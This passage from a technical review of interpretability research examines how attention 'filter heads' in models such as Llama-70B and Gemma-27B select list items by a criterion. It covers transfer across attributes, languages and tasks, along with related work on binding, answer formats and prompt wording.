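The heads located with object questions worked almost as well for professions. In Llama-70B, the causality score was 0.836 for professions and 0.863 for objects, although the search for the heads had used no questions about people. The score was lower for the country of a landmark (0.576) and for nationality (0.504), and close to zero for rhymes (0.041).

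The middle scores are hard to interpret if the lists were as short as the published examples, which have three landmarks or four people. On such lists, a patch that only erased the old criterion would succeed in 25 to 50 percent of trials, depending on the list's length and whether the original answer was still a candidate. Llama-70B's score for landmarks is above that range, and its score for nationality is at the edge. Gemma-27B's scores, 0.410 and 0.305, are inside it. The transferred answer's logit did rise by about 5 to 7 points in both models, but the concept-induction heads also raised it by about 5 points and seldom made that answer the top candidate.

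For the question about Joan Sutherland, a query copied from the nationality version would probably fail more often than one copied from the profession version, even if the model handled the target perfectly in both. Experimenters should therefore compare each result with the score for the same attribute when the question names the value.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude from the rhyme result that the heads filter by meaning rather than by properties such as sound. The heads' attention patterns fit this conclusion. The heads also lose their usual focus on the right item when the question concerns the number of letters in a word or alphabetical order. We would expect this if the keys these heads use contain information about what an item is, but little about its spelling or pronunciation.

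However, the rhyme question is also the only one of these that gives a target instead of naming the value. The score could be low because the criterion is a sound, or because the model has to derive it. The published scores cover only two of the four combinations:

| Property | Question names the value | Question gives a target |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Find the fruit": 0.863 | "Same kind of thing as a peach": no score |
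| Sound | "Which word ends in an 'oo' sound?": no score | "Which word rhymes with glue?": 0.041 |

Sound is the more likely reason given the failures with letters and alphabetical order, since such questions need not involve a target. But the evidence for those failures consists only of attention patterns. Filling in the two empty cells would show which reason is correct.

Other heads might match sounds the way these heads match categories. The poetry head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a query and a key can match on a vowel. Repeating the search in Llama-70B with rhyme questions would show whether that model has a separate set of heads whose queries encode sounds. If so, it would have several mechanisms that work the same way.

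### Other languages and layouts

Criteria transfer between languages with hardly any loss. In Gemma-27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues copied queries between object questions in every combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Scores averaged 0.813 between different languages and 0.807 within the same language. They ranged from 0.760 (French to English) to 0.852 (English to Thai), though chance could account for much of this spread.

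The researchers located the heads with English prompts, so the score of 0.797 from one Thai prompt to another is evidence that the same heads work in both languages. The score from English to Thai is evidence that the criterion can be transferred between languages. The layout of the list also made little difference. Copying between single-line and bulleted lists gave scores of 0.799 to 0.826.

These results make it unlikely that the filter heads match the English word "fruit" with English words that often appear near it. But they do not show that the heads themselves handle several languages, because earlier layers may turn "fruit" and its Thai equivalent into similar vectors, giving the heads much the same input.

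### Counting and checking for presence

Heads located with one of the four selection tasks (choose one, choose a lettered option, first match, last match) generally worked on the other three, with causality scores of at least 70 percent in Llama-70B, but heads located with the lettered task transferred less well. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter may be computationally simpler than producing the item.

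The selection heads failed on counting questions, but the counting heads partly worked on selection questions. This would happen if counting used part of the selection mechanism together with other components that selection doesn't need. But the counting heads can't be essential, since Llama-70B kept 89.80 percent accuracy without them.

The arithmetic of attention suggests why filter heads would be of limited use for counting. Return to the invented example in which a matching item scores 4 and every other item scores 0, and suppose that the list has five items:

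| Matching items | Total weight on matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 93.2% |
| 2 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 98.8% |

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head averages the matching items instead of summing them. If each vehicle contributes the same "vehicle" information, the output for three vehicles is almost the same as for one. A model could still count in other ways, such as with several heads that each respond to a different item, or heads that leave some of their weight on the start token.

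This explanation doesn't work for presence questions, because the same head would clearly distinguish one match from none. But Llama-70B seems to hardly use filter heads for these questions. Accuracy stayed at 98.61 percent without the 21 heads located for this task. Copying those heads' queries from one presence question to another did not reliably change the answer either, so the search may have missed the components that matter.

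The model might also answer "yes" without identifying any item. A head that spread its attention evenly over five items would pick up some "kitchen appliance" information if the list contained a toaster, and none if it didn't. The model could then tell that the list contained a kitchen appliance, but not which item it was. Lengthening the list would test this, because it would dilute the average but should have less effect on a head that attends mostly to the toaster.

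### First and last matches

Comparing the first-match and last-match tasks with the simpler selection tasks shows most clearly that the same heads can work on different tasks even when the criterion transfers poorly between them. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the query mixes the criterion with task-specific information.

Extending the invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each key has a third entry for the item's place in the list, and the query for "first fruit" is (4, 0, −1). A fruit in second place scores 4 − 2 = 2, a fruit in fourth place scores 0, and a phone in first place scores −1. The earlier of two fruits gets the highest score wherever they are in a list of five. But if someone copies this query into a choose-one prompt whose only fruit is in fifth place, the fruit scores 4 − 5 = −1, the same as a phone in first place. If the query favored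 early items more strongly, the phone would score higher than the fruit.

In the opposite transfer, a query for "fruit" with no preference for early items gives both fruits the same score. If nothing else in the model supplied the order, the model would pick the first fruit only half the time. It would then fail the first-match task even though it had received and applied the criterion.

### What the filter heads pass on

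After a filter head finds the plum, it could pass on the plum itself or the plum's place in the list. By copying the heads' outputs between reordered lists, Sen Sharma and colleagues hoped to distinguish these possibilities. An invented pair of prompts in their format would be:

> a. Plum, b. Bus, c. Phone, d. Watch. Which of these is a fruit?

> p. Phone, q. Watch, r. Plum, s. Bus. Which of these is a vehicle?

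The experimenter copies the outputs from the first prompt into the second. The model would normally answer "s". The copied outputs should raise the score of a different letter depending on what they carry:

| Content of the copied outputs | Letter favored |
|---|---|
| The plum | r |
| First place in the list | p |
| The source prompt's letter | a |

The researchers used the 79 heads they had found with unlettered object questions. The patch raised the scores of the source answer and of the item in the same place. It also raised the scores of the letters that these two items had in the second prompt, which would be "r" and "p" in the invented example.

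The researchers consider the result somewhat inconclusive. The 79 heads are in several layers, so the output of an early filter head might carry the criterion "fruit" to a later one, which would find the plum in the new list by itself. The score for "r" would then rise even if no head had passed the plum along. Freezing the later heads' queries while copying the earlier heads' outputs would test this explanation.

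### Order IDs and binding

Researchers call a model's internal information about an item's place in a list the item's order ID. Order IDs also affect the result when Sen Sharma and colleagues copy the whole residual stream at the last two tokens. In the middle layers, this raises the score of the item in the same place as the source answer, but it raises the score of the transferred answer more.

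Studies of binding examine order IDs in more detail. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve one member of a pair after reading a text such as this:

> Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

One proposal is that models combine three mechanisms. For example, a model might be asked what goes with "Tim" when the fourth pair in a list is "Tim" and "tea". The positional mechanism records that the answer is in the fourth pair. The lexical mechanism looks for the item paired with "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" that an earlier step found.

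The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions like "Who loves tea?", though it seems redundant otherwise. The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so the state at "Tim" cannot record what he loves, and a search for "tea" would not find that state. An earlier step has to connect "tea" with Tim and pass on a pointer to his name.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers copied the state at the last token from a second prompt into the first. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Ann loves. The possible answers in the first prompt are:

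| Mechanism | Content of the copied state | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None | Nothing relevant | Tea |

"Pie" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the researchers ran a control in which the answer to that prompt was "cod", a word absent from the first. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier state therefore seems to contain a pointer that works only if the word is in the text, while the later state seems to contain the word itself.

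The same control would help show what the filter heads output. One could copy their outputs from a run on a list with a plum into a run on a list that has a cherry but no plum. If the outputs contain the finished answer, "plum" should become more likely; if they pass on the criterion, "cherry" should.

### Longer lists

Earlier studies had explained retrieval from short texts by position alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this explanation fails with 20 groups of items. In Gemma-2-2B, position determined the answer when the copied state pointed to the first or last groups, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers when the state pointed to the middle groups. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated one, as if the state specified position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The researchers found this mixture of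 mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then modeled the score for the item in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i=i_L] + w_R\,[i=i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group $i_P$ that the positional mechanism indicates. Its width σ depends on that group's position in the list. The other two terms add to the score only at the groups $i_L$ and $i_R$ that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The *w*'s are weights learned from data.

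The table shows how closely versions of this formula matched Gemma-2-2B's probabilities when each group had three members. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
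| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The reflexive mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in its group, as the "Who loves tea?" example suggests, and the lexical mechanism matters most when it comes last. Predictions based on exact position alone do worse than giving every group the same probability, partly because the measure penalizes confident errors. They become much more accurate when they allow for imprecision. Much of the failure therefore comes from assuming that the model represents position exactly.

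These scores come from patched runs in which the three mechanisms point to different groups. In an ordinary prompt the mechanisms agree, so imprecise positional information does not necessarily cause an error, though it may in long texts. When the researchers put a total of 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, positional information nearly vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

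Most of the filter-head experiments use lists of three to eight items, where order IDs are probably fairly precise. With 20 candidates, we might expect the model to mistakenly pick an item next to the right one more often. This is an inference, because list matching doesn't require the model to remember who loves what.

Position in a text can also stand for a relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui used texts in which, for example, a table is made in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush is designed in France and made in China. Given "table to Australia, brush to", the model should continue with "China". The prompt doesn't name the relation, so the model has to infer it from the table's pairing with Australia, as it must infer the value in a target-matching question.

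In work from March 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, researchers found directions in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B that encode which object a country belongs to and which relation connects them. Objects and relations are each numbered in the order they are introduced. Shifting the state at "Australia" from the first relation to the second made "France" more likely and "China" less likely, so the model may identify the relation partly by its place in that order. But relations with similar meanings also had similar representations, so the directions encode more than order.

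An earlier paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), found that GPT-2 small has a dedicated code for an item's position in a list, held in a three-dimensional subspace. The model had to repeat a shopping list and supply the missing item, and its accuracy fell as the list grew and more items had to share the subspace. Intervening on the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20 percent. GPT-2 is a very early model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

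### From an item to a letter

To answer a lettered question, the model must convert its choice into a label. The output-copying experiment gives some evidence about when this happens. The two prompts used different letters, and the patch raised the scores of the letters that the favored items had in the second prompt. The model must therefore have looked up these letters after receiving the copied information.

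Earlier work suggests that an option's position in the list could link it to its answer letter. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite Lieberum and colleagues (2023), who studied Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, and found attention heads that attend to the correct letter and encode the option's "order ID", or position. On this account, if the fourth option is the clothing, filtering identifies it and these heads fetch the fourth letter. Sen Sharma and colleagues also cite Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), who found that attention in the middle layers promotes the answer letters.

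The model could also get the letter from the item itself. In "d. Dress", the letter comes first, so the model can copy "d" into the state at "Dress" as it reads the list. A head that later attends to "Dress" could then retrieve both the item and its letter. Swapping only the order IDs of two options would distinguish these two routes, because the answer should change only if the model finds the letter by its position in the list.

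### How the answer format changes the components

A model may use different components to report the same judgment in different formats. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) compared requests for a rating from 1 to 5 with requests for a label such as "Yes" or "No". In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but neither suits a matching pair.

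The researchers searched five models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families for connections that affect the judgment. They scored each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component between a pair of contrasting prompts by the sensitivity of the rating to the receiving component's input. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer of the strongest connections carried nearly all of the judgment signal.

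The researchers found a shared part in the middle to late layers, followed by separate parts for each answer format. For judgments of grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analyzed contributed to both formats, 9 only to ratings and 5 only to labels. This division is partly a result of defining the shared part as whatever appears in both circuits, so it would mean little without causal tests. They report that interventions, including copying activations between formats, support the division.

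The shared part also affects tasks other than judging. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B reduced accuracy on a set of clinical knowledge questions from 78 to 48 percent. Removing an equal number of random components of the same type reduced accuracy to about 20 percent, so the shared part matters for this knowledge, but less than other components do.

For the peach question, this account predicts that switching the requested answer between "plum", "b" and "yes" would change the late components more than the components that compare the fruits. The high transfer scores among the selection tasks fit this prediction, but presence questions do not, because filter heads seem unimportant for them even though the criterion is the same.

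### How wording changes the components

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether a change of wording brings in different components, depending on which type of attention head they compare. A model seems to handle instructions and examples differently when they compare one type, but in much the same way when they compare another.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that demonstrate it, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Davidson and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that function vectors come from mostly different attention heads for the two kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues instead looked for heads whose outputs, when translated into words, describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output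 of one such head translates into words like "cities" for the capital question and "companies" for a question about who makes a product.

On average, the two styles shared 73 percent of these heads across 17 tasks. The criterion was lenient, since a head counted if its top ten words included a suitable one in just 10 percent of a style's prompts. But patching also supports the overlap. When the researchers copied the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The improvement varied by task, with the heads accounting for 10 to 90 percent of performance.

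Wording still affected accuracy, by up to a factor of four on antonyms. Yang and colleagues found that prompts that led to correct answers usually activated the shared heads more strongly, and that amplifying these heads corrected some of the failures. A difference in accuracy between two wordings is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the same mechanism could be more active with one wording than with the other.

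In target matching, "find the fruit" describes what the model should look for, while "find the same kind of thing as a peach" gives an example. If models represent described and demonstrated tasks in a common form, they might do the same with criteria that are stated and criteria they derive from an example. But an example such as "England: London" demonstrates a whole task, whereas the peach supplies only the category to look for, so the result makes a common format for criteria plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

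### Four models and their successors

Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in all four models they tested. The table shows the causality scores for heads located with object questions. The scores for nationality and landmarks come from prompts that include an instruction to recall the relevant facts, because the researchers report these scores for the smaller models only with that instruction.

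| Attribute | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Nationality, with instruction | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Landmark, with instruction | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

The attributes rank in a similar order in every model, and objects and professions score well above the other two. Model size has no consistent effect. Llama-70B does better than Llama-8B on every attribute, but Gemma-9B scores higher than Gemma-27B on three of the four. Transfer between tasks was slightly weaker in the two smaller models. The researchers suggest that with fewer parameters, each head may have to serve several purposes, so its query mixes the criterion with other information.

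Attention heads in one model don't naturally correspond to heads in another, so "the same mechanism" can only mean that some heads in each model do the same job. All four models are transformers from two families released in 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that other families may filter lists without such heads.

Gema and colleagues studied related types of head in newer models. They located heads in Qwen3-8B by testing retrieval of facts in different words, and these heads also affect performance on other tasks. Ablating 50 of them reduced accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. The effects on such tasks were less consistent in Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1.

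In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ran an ablation test across tasks, which the filter-head study did not do, but they tested heads that retrieve facts from company reports. They located heads with one of eight tasks, removed them, and measured accuracy on all eight. In each of three models with seven to eight billion parameters, removing the heads broadly lowered accuracy on the other tasks, which favors a shared pool of heads within a model. Removing the heads located with a given task was not consistently damaging across models.

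Reasoning models would need a different test. Once such a model has written "A peach is a fruit", the rest of the problem is a stated-criterion task, which filter heads could complete even if they could not use a target directly. The test would have to compare queries from before and after that sentence.

A model without attention has no queries or keys, so it has no filter heads. Mamba, for example, carries a running state of fixed size through the text. An experimenter could still copy that state from the end of one prompt to the end of another, but it would contain the old list as well as the criterion, so they would first have to find the part that represents "fruit".
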